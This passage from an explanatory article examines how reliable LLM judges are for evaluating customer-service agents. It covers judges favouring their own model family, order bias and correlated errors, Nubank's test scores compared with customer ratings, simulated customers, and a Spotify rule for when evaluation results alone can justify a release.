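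If real quality explained the preference, adjusting for the human labels should have reduced it. On the 248 pairs available for this test, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of support by about 45% before the adjustment and 47% after. The labels are useful evidence because they didn't come from a model, but they are noisy. Agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.48, so the labels may miss some differences in quality.

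Familiar wording is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word. The typical probability was about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Judges also tended to support the answers they found more predictable. After adjustment for predictability, the increase in odds for the same family fell from about 35% to 12%. (The underlying coefficient fell by 61%.)

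This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Similar training could make a text both easier for a judge to predict and closer to that judge's standards. But if familiar wording is the cause, it would explain why hiding the authors' names had so little effect in the medical study.

### Verdicts that changed with the order

Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. That is more than ordinary inconsistency can easily explain. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is:

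2 × p × (1 − p)

This probability can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when p is 0.5 and the judge is guessing. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so the order must have influenced its choices. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q would reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)², which matches Gemma's rate when q is about 0.88. Yi reversed 53.4% of its verdicts, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%.

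Asking for a verdict in both orders stops this habit from favouring any family. It also counts a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, which can hide a real preference. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family preference was 21.1 points, but those pairs aren't representative because the more consistent judges contributed more of them.

The make-up of the panel also affected who won. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each family as the standard. Switching to a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%. Family preference probably explains only part of this, since the Gemma judge mostly followed the order of the answers and any change of judges will alter some close results.

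The refund shop's judge reads one transcript at a time, so order bias doesn't arise. It becomes a problem if the shop shows a judge the old and new agents' replies side by side and asks which is better. The shop should then ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

### Newer judges and customer-service conversations

The four families in the crossed experiment date from 2024. Their judges compared single answers to English prompts, with no tool calls or long conversations. Two other studies from 2026 are closer to how companies test agents.

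In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same τ²-bench transcripts on a seven-point scale. The transcripts came from 25 agent configurations using models from six companies. GPT-5.5 scored about 0.8 points lower overall, but the gap between the judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the wider gap to self-preference in the Claude judge. With only two judges, some of it could also come from GPT-5.5 scoring Claude agents too low or OpenAI agents too high.

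The two judges still ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. A preference of 0.75 points is more likely to matter when an agent has to reach a fixed pass mark. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using a judge from another family to set that mark.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, compared four judges on simulated customer complaints. They adjusted for how strict each judge was, then subtracted the other three judges' average score for the same conversation. These are the average differences for four of the agents, in standard deviations:

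| Judge | DeepSeek agent | GPT-5 agent | Llama agent | Qwen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | **0.15** | 0.13 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | **0.09** | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.19 | −0.22 | **0.27** | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.11 | **0.19** |

Every judge graded the agent from its own family most generously. That agent was also the same model as the judge, so this is better evidence of self-preference than of family preference. GPT-5 gave no clear advantage to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and graded GPT-4o mini more harshly than the other judges did.

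The preferences were too small to change the order of the best agents. All four judges, including the DeepSeek judge, ranked the GPT-5 agent first, DeepSeek second, Qwen third and GPT-4o fourth.

### Studies that found little or no effect

*User as Code* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents remember facts about their users, had Claude Opus 4.7 re-score 7,700 answers. The ranking of the memory systems stayed the same, and Opus's verdicts agreed with the original judge's at a kappa of at least 0.74 for every system. This supports the ranking but is only weak evidence against family preference. The main comparison used the same underlying model for every memory system, so a preference for that model's text would have raised all the scores together.

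*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 judges and eight Indian languages, but it tested directly for family preference only on health answers in three of those languages. Judges from two families treated their own family's answers much as the other judges did, with differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations. The smallest preference in the complaint study was 0.09. The judges' scores on these health answers were only weakly correlated with one another, so a small preference could have been hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that family preference isn't equally strong everywhere.

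### When judges agree with one another but not with people

Mukherjee and colleagues' main finding is that agreement among judges can be a poor guide to agreement with people. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores:

| Quality scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
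|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented claims | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. On the third, which raters could check against stated requirements, it was 88%. A team that measured only agreement between judges would have missed that the judges and the people were applying different standards.

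Averaging more judges' scores improved agreement with people, but only up to a point. For acceptable language, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. The average of five judges reached about 0.38, and the trend suggests that adding more similar judges would not raise it much above 0.40. A third person's scores reached 0.43. For meeting the task's requirements, averaging two judges was enough to match a third person.

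If this pattern holds for agents, a second judge would help the refund shop more on some questions than on others. Two judges who agree that a reply contradicts the refund policy are probably right, but their agreement that a reply suits a frustrated customer would be weaker evidence that customers think so.

### How shared errors weaken a panel

Some teams use a panel of judges from several families and take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

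0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Most real panels are somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose the three judges share a single verdict on 39% of items and judge the rest independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39. Their majority is then right on about 86% of items (0.39 × 80% + 0.61 × 89.6%).

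A correlation of 0.39 is what Kohli measured in the nine-judge panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Choosing judges from different families made little difference in that experiment. The average correlation between errors was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. These were the three most similar pairs:

| Pair of judges | Correlation between errors |
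|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |

All three pairs combine models from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the original nine were worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

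All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

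Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared about 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Models also seem confident in some of the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test with 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models all got six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually chose it again in repeated runs.

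Bodhwani and colleagues found the same problem with agent transcripts. Among 87 pairs of agents whose true success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the best single judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27, or 31%. Averaging four judges, two Claude and two GPT models, also gave 27 errors. But declining to rank a pair when the difference in scores was within the judge's normal variation reduced errors to 14.8% of the remaining pairs.

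### Choosing a judge for an agent

Using a judge from a different model family prevents an agent from gaining an advantage by being built on the same model as the judge or a closely related one. This matters most when a team compares agents from different families or requires agents to reach a fixed score. It matters less when comparing two versions of an agent built on the same model, because the judge's preference should affect both about equally, unless its errors differ between the versions.

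A judge from another family isn't necessarily neutral. In the complaint study, the DeepSeek judge scored the GPT-5 agent higher than the other judges did, and the Llama and Qwen agents lower. A shop that used DeepSeek as its cross-family judge to choose between those three agents could still favour the GPT-5 agent. Scoring the same transcripts with judges from several families would be safer, because it would show whether the preferred agent changes.

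Even with a second model family or a larger panel, the judges still need to be calibrated against human labels, because they may all share a mistake. Adding judges also does not provide evidence that is missing from the transcript, such as a second payment that appears only in the shop's records.

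## Test scores and customer satisfaction at Nubank

Human labels can show that a judge recognises certain mistakes, but not whether fewer mistakes make customers happier. The best documented evidence on whether they do comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared test results with customer ratings for successive versions of the bank's support agents. They presented the paper at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026.

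### Judges for a card-delivery agent

Nubank's main example is an agent that answers "Where is my card?" It looks up the delivery records, asks about the address and, in later versions, can order a replacement. Three analysts from the bank's operations staff labelled past conversations for five kinds of error and explained each decision. The majority label counted as correct.

The team then used a program called GEPA to improve the judges' instructions. GPT-4.1 mini judged the conversations, and GPT-5.1 studied its mistakes, read the analysts' explanations and proposed new wording. After about 500 rounds, the team tested the judges on conversations it had held back:

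| What the judge checks | Labelled conversations | Always giving the commoner label | First instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the customer's address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Concise replies | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| Complete resolution | 90 | 51% | not reported | not reported |

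The first address judge was less accurate than a judge that gave every conversation the same label. The optimised judge was much more accurate, at 89%, but the test set contained only 27 of the 90 conversations, so it labelled 24 of 27 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 96%.

Nubank requires a minimum level of agreement with people before it trusts a judge. Gupta and colleagues don't give the threshold, but they mention a kappa above 0.8 as a sign of well-defined labels. If each judge flags errors about as often as the analysts do, the accuracies in the table imply kappas of only 0.45 to 0.68.

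The judges agreed with one another much more closely when they used the optimised instructions. The team gave the instructions for the card-reissue check to seven models. With the first version, kappa was 0.109 between the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families and 0.00 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. With the optimised version, it was 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 0.895 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3. The paper concludes that clear instructions give stable scores across vendors, but all seven models come from OpenAI.

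The explanation for the 0.00 is also puzzling. Gupta and colleagues say GPT-4.1 mini gave every conversation the same label, but a judge that did that would be right about half the time, and the table reports 78%.

### Eleven versions of one agent

Nubank scored each new version on real or simulated conversations and dropped the ones that did badly. The others went live for 1% of customers at first, then for more, in randomised comparisons known as A/B tests. The bank tracked two results:

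- **Transactional net promoter score (tNPS)** comes from a survey right after the conversation that asks whether the customer would recommend the service. It is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.
- **Self-service rate** is the share of customers who finish without help from a person.

The versions that did better in tests generally did better with customers. V8 and V10 cut the average failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points compared with V0, the first version, and had the largest gains in tNPS, at 37 points. V6 hardly improved in the tests, and its tNPS hardly changed either. The self-service rate followed a similar pattern and rose by 29 points overall.

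The score can rise 37 points if 18 or 19 in every hundred customers change from detractors to promoters, because each change lowers the percentage of detractors and raises the percentage of promoters. A 37-point gain therefore doesn't mean that 37% more customers were satisfied.

The gain is also large partly because V0 was so limited. It could search help articles and transfer customers to a person, but it couldn't trace a card or order a new one. Later versions could do both. An agent that can replace a lost card would score higher than one that can't on almost any sensible test, and most customers would prefer it. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the tests can separate two versions of similar quality.

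V6 is more informative because the tests correctly flagged it as a later version that customers liked no better than V0. If test scores and tNPS had both risen just because the team added features, V6 should have done well on both. A comparison of two underlying models also suggests that the tests track customer satisfaction. The GPT-5 version failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every check except conciseness, and it also did better with customers.

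But there are only eleven versions, all of one agent. The same team built the agent and the tests, and used the failures the tests found to decide what to fix. The team couldn't choose the customers' ratings, though, so the link with tNPS is better evidence than the falling failure rate alone.

The published comparison also can't show whether customers would have liked the versions that Nubank's tests rejected, because those versions never reached the live trials. If the tests had rejected ten versions and customers would have liked three of them, the comparison would look the same.

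### The other four agents

Nubank used the same method for four more agents. These are the changes in live A/B tests, in percentage points, with the remaining gap to the bank's human agents:

| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service | tNPS compared with human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
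| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Customer satisfaction, measured by tNPS, rose in all five cases, but the improvement in test results didn't reliably predict by how much. The debt agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, yet its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and its failures of empathy by 11, but its tNPS rose by just 4.5. A team could reasonably use such tests to choose between versions of one agent, but not to forecast how much customer satisfaction will rise.

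The gap between AI and human agents is hard to interpret because people handle the more difficult cases. Gupta said in a 2026 conference talk that several AI agents had since overtaken the human score, but that comparison has the same problem.

An agent can also raise its tNPS by passing hard conversations to a person. Suppose 70% of its conversations are easy and have a tNPS of 60, while the rest are hard and have a tNPS of −20. Its overall score is 36. If it passes on every hard conversation, its score rises to 60, although it handles the easy ones no better than before.

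Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and the self-service rate helps check for it. The rate rose for four of the five agents, so handing over more cases can't fully explain their gains. It may still explain part of the card-delivery agent's gain, because one change to that agent was to detect frustrated customers and transfer them early. The ability to order replacement cards could have raised the self-service rate by more than these transfers lowered it.

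### A fault outside the conversation

The product-explanation agent was the only one whose self-service rate fell. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to requests to the language model that temporarily failed. The agent's tNPS still rose 12.3 points, perhaps partly because customers who ended up talking to a person didn't rate the agent.

Offline conversations hadn't revealed the problem because they can show whether an agent explains a product well, but not whether the model will respond when thousands of customers are using it. Even rare failures add up in an agent that calls the model repeatedly. If one request in 200 fails and a conversation needs eight requests, about 4% of conversations will have at least one failure.

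A live probe could hit the same fault, but probes are slow to reveal a small drop in the pass rate. Counting failed requests in the server logs would probably give a much earlier warning.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Nubank relies on simulation partly because few customers answer surveys. On the bank's engineering blog, Gupta and Braithwaite give the low response rate as a reason for having a judge score every conversation. A follow-up paper, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), tested whether simulated conversations give the same results as real ones. A language model played the customer and also supplied the results of the agent's tool calls. The same judges scored 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four deployed versions of the card-delivery agent.

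The table shows the average failure rates. The last column is for a simpler simulator that the team built for comparison by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol directly:

| Version | Real customers | Nubank's simulator | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, delivery lookups | 41% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, blocks duplicate reissues | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1, new routing rules | 36% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, can update addresses | 30% | 30% | 46% |

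Nubank's simulator correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two. Its correlation with the real scores was an encouraging 0.74, but with so few versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time. The simple simulator ranked the best version last, and its correlation was −0.09. A team that builds its own simulator can't assume that a strong model will make it realistic.

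Nubank's simulated customers weren't very lifelike either. They typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. The simulation also goes no further than the agent's tools, so it doesn't test the bank's own systems, their speed or the effects of an action. Because the same judges scored both sets, the experiment can't show whether customers agree with the judges.

The team then used the simulator to develop the card-management agent, which replaced the card-delivery agent and handles more kinds of request. In simulation, the first version unnecessarily transferred the customer to a person in 22.4% of conversations, and the fifth did so in 16.0%. Two versions with manually revised instructions did so in 34.0% of conversations.

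In the live test, the new agent beat the old card-delivery agent by 36.7 points on tNPS (95% confidence interval 32.8 to 40.6) and 4.9 points on self-service. This is strong evidence that the new agent was better, but not that the simulator ranked the versions correctly, because the live test didn't compare the fifth version with the first. The old agent may have been a weak baseline if many customers wanted something other than a delivery update.

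In a later experiment, the team tested 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose a version of Qwen3.5. Its average failure rate over four checks was 20.9%, compared with 17.2% for the GPT-5.2 agent already in use. Most of the difference came from a check on retrieving information, which Qwen failed 35.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 failed 2.4% of the time.

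The team saw this as a weakness it could fix and revised the instructions. In the live test, Qwen raised self-service by 8.8 points, with no clear change in tNPS. A rule that rejected any model with a worse average would have excluded Qwen.

Simulation also seems to have saved time, though how much is unclear. Rajpal and Gupta (2026), in *Simulation-Maxxing*, say that Nubank releases agents 20 times faster. Alcobaça and colleagues report a smaller speedup, from 21.2 days per version for the card-delivery agent to 4.4 days for its successor. The successor started with the older agent's instructions and tools, which probably saved time too. Rajpal runs the company that sells the simulator and also co-wrote the follow-up paper.

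### Evidence from other companies

A similar pattern appeared at Keeta, a food-delivery company owned by Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a smaller model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service. Over six versions, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Real customers' satisfaction with the smaller model rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

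The tests showed the right direction of change in customer satisfaction but overstated the last version's advantage over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's fault rate was 4.60%, more than twice the last version's, yet Jiang and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal in customer satisfaction.

Meta has published a larger test, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). Before the live experiments began, the researchers predicted whether changes to an AI assistant would make people use it more. In 113 comparisons, their method made 75 definite predictions. The live results confirmed 58, contradicted none and were inconclusive for the other 17. One component of the method, a score for how likely users were to return, predicted the wrong direction 31 times when used alone. On a separate set of comparisons, five other evaluators in use at Meta all did worse than the combined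 method.

Some judge scores may have little to do with what a company wants. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes a pilot with 14 sales conversations. The judge rated AI agents above human sellers on empathy and on remembering what the customer had said, but the AI agents made no sales. The sample is far too small to settle much, but the finding is a good reason to check a judge's criteria against real results.

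### Satisfied customers whose problem remains

Customers can be satisfied with an agent that hasn't solved their problem. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations without telling them whether the agent had completed the task. The raters were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of those, or 57.5%. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction was almost no help in predicting whether the agent had succeeded.

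These raters were reading about somebody else's problem, and a real customer may be quicker to notice that nothing has been fixed. But Nubank asks for a rating right after the conversation, before a replacement card could arrive. A customer might give the agent the highest rating for promising a new card and still be waiting two weeks later. Nubank could look for such cases by comparing its ratings with its delivery records.

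## A release rule tried on 183 past experiments

Nubank's test scores and customer ratings generally rose together, but the bank still put each promising version through a live experiment. Many teams would like to skip that step for at least some changes, because live experiments take time and the number of users available for them is limited. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), an October paper from Spotify, proposes a rule for deciding when they can skip it.

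### Four kinds of evidence about a test

The rule depends on whether a change that raises the test score also improves the result for users. It's easy to confuse this with other questions about a test, so Schultzberg distinguishes four levels of validity:

| Level | What it compares | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers | The judge's labels agree with people's |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
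| Unit | Users within one experiment | The test measure and the live result, both recorded for the same user |
| Trial | Changes to one product | Past changes with both a test effect and a live effect |

The refund shop's 200 labelled runs are output-level evidence, and a leaderboard is at best cross-system evidence. The shop cannot determine from either whether its next prompt revision will help customers.

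The unit and trial levels are harder to tell apart. Suppose every change makes an agent's replies longer and affects customers only through their length. The extra length helps customers in half of the changes and annoys them in the other half. Within each experiment, length fully explains the effect on customers. But a test that measures length can't predict whether the next change will help, because the chance of harm is 50% whatever the result. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients with a better blood marker live longer, but a drug that improves the marker doesn't help anyone live longer.

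### From past changes to a rule

Schultzberg's rule needs trial-level evidence, and it works in four steps:

1. Collect past changes of the same kind, each with its effect on the test score, its effect in a live experiment, and the standard error of both.
2. Remove the sampling noise to estimate how closely the true effects are related.
3. For a new change, use its test effect to estimate the chance that its live effect is zero or negative.
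4. Release the change if that chance is at most 10%. Reject it if the chance of a positive effect is at most 10%. Otherwise, run a live experiment.

The paper's example is an invented support agent with 200 past changes. The variance of their true effects (in squared percentage points) is 4 for the test score and 0.09 for the share of problems resolved. The squared correlation between the two kinds of effect is 0.6. The team sees only estimates of these effects, with standard errors of 1 point for the test and 0.3 points for the live experiment.

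Noise adds the square of the standard error to each variance. The real share of the variation is therefore 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the test and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the live results, which gives:

observed squared correlation = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that took the 0.24 at face value might abandon a useful test. The correction is simple if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Such errors spread out both sets of results, but they don't make the two move together, so the covariance stays at about 0.465. The team subtracts the noise from each variance and recalculates:

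corrected squared correlation = 0.465² / [(5 − 1) × (0.18 − 0.09)] ≈ 0.6

The average change in the example raises the test score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. For a new change, the prediction is:

predicted live effect = 0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (test effect − 0.5)

The divisor is 5 rather than 4 because the new change's test effect is also noisy. The true live effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Treating that variation as a normal distribution gives the chances below:

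| Test effect | Predicted live effect | Chance that the live effect isn't positive | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Release |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | Live experiment |
| 0 | 0.00 points | 49% | Live experiment |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Reject |

The exact limits are +2.94 points for a release and −3.02 for a rejection. The rule releases 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so four out of five still need a live experiment even though the correlation is fairly strong. The rule would decide 43% of changes without a live experiment if the squared correlation were 0.9, and 3% if it were 0.3.

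About 5% of the releases in the example would be mistakes, because most of them meet the limit by a wide margin. That margin shrinks if developers keep revising a change until it barely passes.

The calculation also assumes the team knows the variances and the correlation, but in practice it has to estimate them from past changes. Schultzberg simulated this with a stricter target of 5% mistaken releases. When the rule was based on 100 past changes, mistaken releases exceeded the target in 20% of simulations, and with 400 they did so in 6%. Few teams have that many comparable live experiments, and Nubank's main example had eleven versions.

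### Misleading records of past changes

Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. In one of Schultzberg's constructed examples, test and live effects are unrelated within each of two groups, but one group averages high on both and the other averages low on both. When the groups are combined, the squared correlation is 0.81.

A simulation shows how combining different kinds of change could affect a release decision. The squared correlation was 0.72 for a group resembling prompt revisions, 0.02 for one resembling model replacements, and 0.27 for the two combined. A rule based on the combined record released about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6% of those releases were mistakes, against a target of 5%. A rule based only on model replacements would have sent them all to live experiments. This is a reason for caution with Nubank's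 record too, because its versions differed so much in what they could do.

The way a team collected its record of experiments can also distort the estimate. If the team ran live experiments only on changes that had already done well in tests, the noise correction can subtract too much and produce a perfect correlation when the true one is 0.6. If it calculated the test score and the live result from the same conversations, their errors are no longer independent. In a simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raised the estimate from about 0.6 to 0.98.

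The rule did worst when the changes were a hidden mixture, with one in five coming from a group with a weaker link. In that case, 26% of releases were mistakes, well above the promised maximum of 10%. The estimated correlation was nearly right for the mixture as a whole, so it didn't reveal the problem.

### A judge that is less accurate on one version

Removing sampling noise does nothing about a judge that makes systematic mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it fails. (For the refund shop's judge, specificity is its recall, and sensitivity is one minus its false-alarm rate.) If p is the true share of correct answers:

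observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose version A answers 80% of questions correctly and version B answers 82%. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, perhaps because B words its answers in a less familiar way.

- **Version A:** 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80.0%
- **Version B:** 0.90 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 77.4%

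The better version appears 2.6 points worse. A's score is exactly right because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel out, so checking A alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

If the judge's sensitivity had been 0.95 for both versions, B would have scored 81.5%, and its two-point lead would have shrunk to 1.5 points. As long as the judge is better than chance, equal error rates change only the size of the gap between versions. If the error rates differ, the worse version can score higher, and here a difference in sensitivity of just under two points is enough to erase B's lead. Running more test tasks would make the team more certain of the result without correcting this error.

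Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which judges reversed the ranking of two models on a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. One of the judges was a Gemma model, so a preference for its own family can't explain the result.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports another reversal, this time between two agents. Four models judged old τ-bench conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, the database check put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind Claude, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put it 17.8 points ahead. The main reason seems to be the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which also accounted for most of the violations AgentPex flagged. Claude broke it in every conversation.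 GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. A company that cared about correct refunds and exchanges would have chosen the worse agent by following GPT-6 Sol's verdicts, though the judge was arguably applying the policy more strictly than the database check does.

Model judges can also make an upgrade look bigger than it is. Li had three models judge patches by 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. In 60 comparisons between successive versions, the judges' verdicts indicated eight improvements that the benchmark's tests couldn't establish, and didn't indicate three that the tests did establish. None of the 60 was a confident reversal like the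 one in retail, so unequal errors don't always lead to a bad decision.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true share of correct answers, as in the refund shop. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. The correction gives the right figure for B, 82%, if the team uses the judge's error rates on B's answers. If the team reuses the rates from A, it gives 76.5%, and B seems 3.5 points worse than A, compared with 2.6 before the correction.

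Reusing old rates saves money on labelling, but in Li's coding comparisons it raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests labelling a small sample from each new version to check whether the old calibration still holds. The judge's verdicts may then add little to what the labels show. With 80 tasks whose results were known for both versions, adding the verdicts narrowed Li's confidence intervals by only about 5%.

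### What a team stops seeing after release

A team that starts using the rule stops collecting some of the evidence behind it. In the support-agent example, the team now runs live experiments only on changes with test effects between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large test gains stop helping customers, any harm will come from changes the team released without measuring their live effect.

This could happen if developers learn, deliberately or not, to write changes that score well with the judge. Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per period. From the seventh period on, true test gains beyond two points brought smaller and smaller live benefits and eventually did harm. The rule still released about 19 changes per period, of which about six (31%) were mistakes.

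A monitor that compared results from the remaining live experiments with the rule's predictions detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. A better monitor wouldn't solve this in general, because results from the middle range are compatible with any failure rate among the released changes.

The remedy is to run live experiments on a random sample of the would-be releases. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the releases it doubts will get biased results. In the example, audited releases should improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, so results well below that are a warning. With audits of 40% of releases, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after it began. The team then went back to live experiments for every change. Mistaken releases after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

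Auditing 40% of releases would add only about eight experiments per period to the roughly 120 that the rule already calls for. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, since the experiment can run during the release while a small share of users stays on the old version. A team could audit some rejections in the same way, which would supply evidence that Nubank lacks.

### The Upworthy headlines

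Schultzberg tried the method on real data from tests of headlines, not AI agents. The media site Upworthy had randomly assigned readers to see different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Schultzberg excluded tests with too few views and tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, then kept one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests.

For the test score, GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clear it was about what readers would get. The live result was the difference in the share of readers who clicked.

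The link was very weak, with a corrected squared correlation of 0.023, so differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Noise doesn't explain the weak link, since the paper estimates that 93% of the variation in the test effects and 74% of the variation in the live effects was real. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale before releasing a headline untested, so it sent all 183 changes to a live experiment.

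Schultzberg also sorted the changes into ten kinds by what the new headline added or dropped. The highest squared correlation for any kind was 0.15, and none of the ten correlations was clearly different from zero. Each kind had only 9 to 27 changes, so a useful correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

The weak result is unsurprising, because a headline can attract clicks by not telling readers what they will get. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and uses it to show that a precise test can still be useless for predicting a live result. It is encouraging that the rule didn't release anything based on a useless test, but because it released nothing, the trial can't show that its releases are safe. The evidence for the 10% limit still comes from mathematics and simulations.

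### Three weak points in Meta's predictions

Meta's method for predicting live results, which made no wrong-direction predictions in 113 comparisons, comes with a checklist for finding out why a test fails to predict. According to Li and colleagues, the link between a test and a live result can break in three places:

- **Between the training label and the live result.** Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would return within six hours, but the live experiments measured engagement over seven days.
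- **Between the scoring model and the assistant's behaviour.** The model learned from conversations with earlier assistants, and it may misjudge a new assistant that behaves differently.
- **Between the test suite and the experiment.** The test conversations may be unrepresentative or too short, or the way of combining their scores may hide a difference that matters to users.

The order matters for diagnosis. If returning within six hours is a poor sign of lasting engagement, better test conversations won't fix the predictions.

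Upworthy's test seems to have failed at the first of these points, since clarity was a poor stand-in for clicks. Meta's raw score instead failed when the new assistant used a model from a different capability tier than the old one. There were 35 such comparisons, and they produced all 31 of the score's wrong-direction predictions and only one correct one. The full method, which also takes the tiers into account, made 33 predictions and got them all right.

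That success may not help much with everyday decisions, because Meta uses the method mainly to choose between training checkpoints of one model or versions of a prompt, where the tier is usually the same. In the 78 same-tier comparisons, live results confirmed 25 of the full method's 42 predictions and 23 of the raw score's 40, and contradicted none. The improvement over the raw score is too small to be sure of. As with the mixed records, the good overall result came largely from big differences between models.

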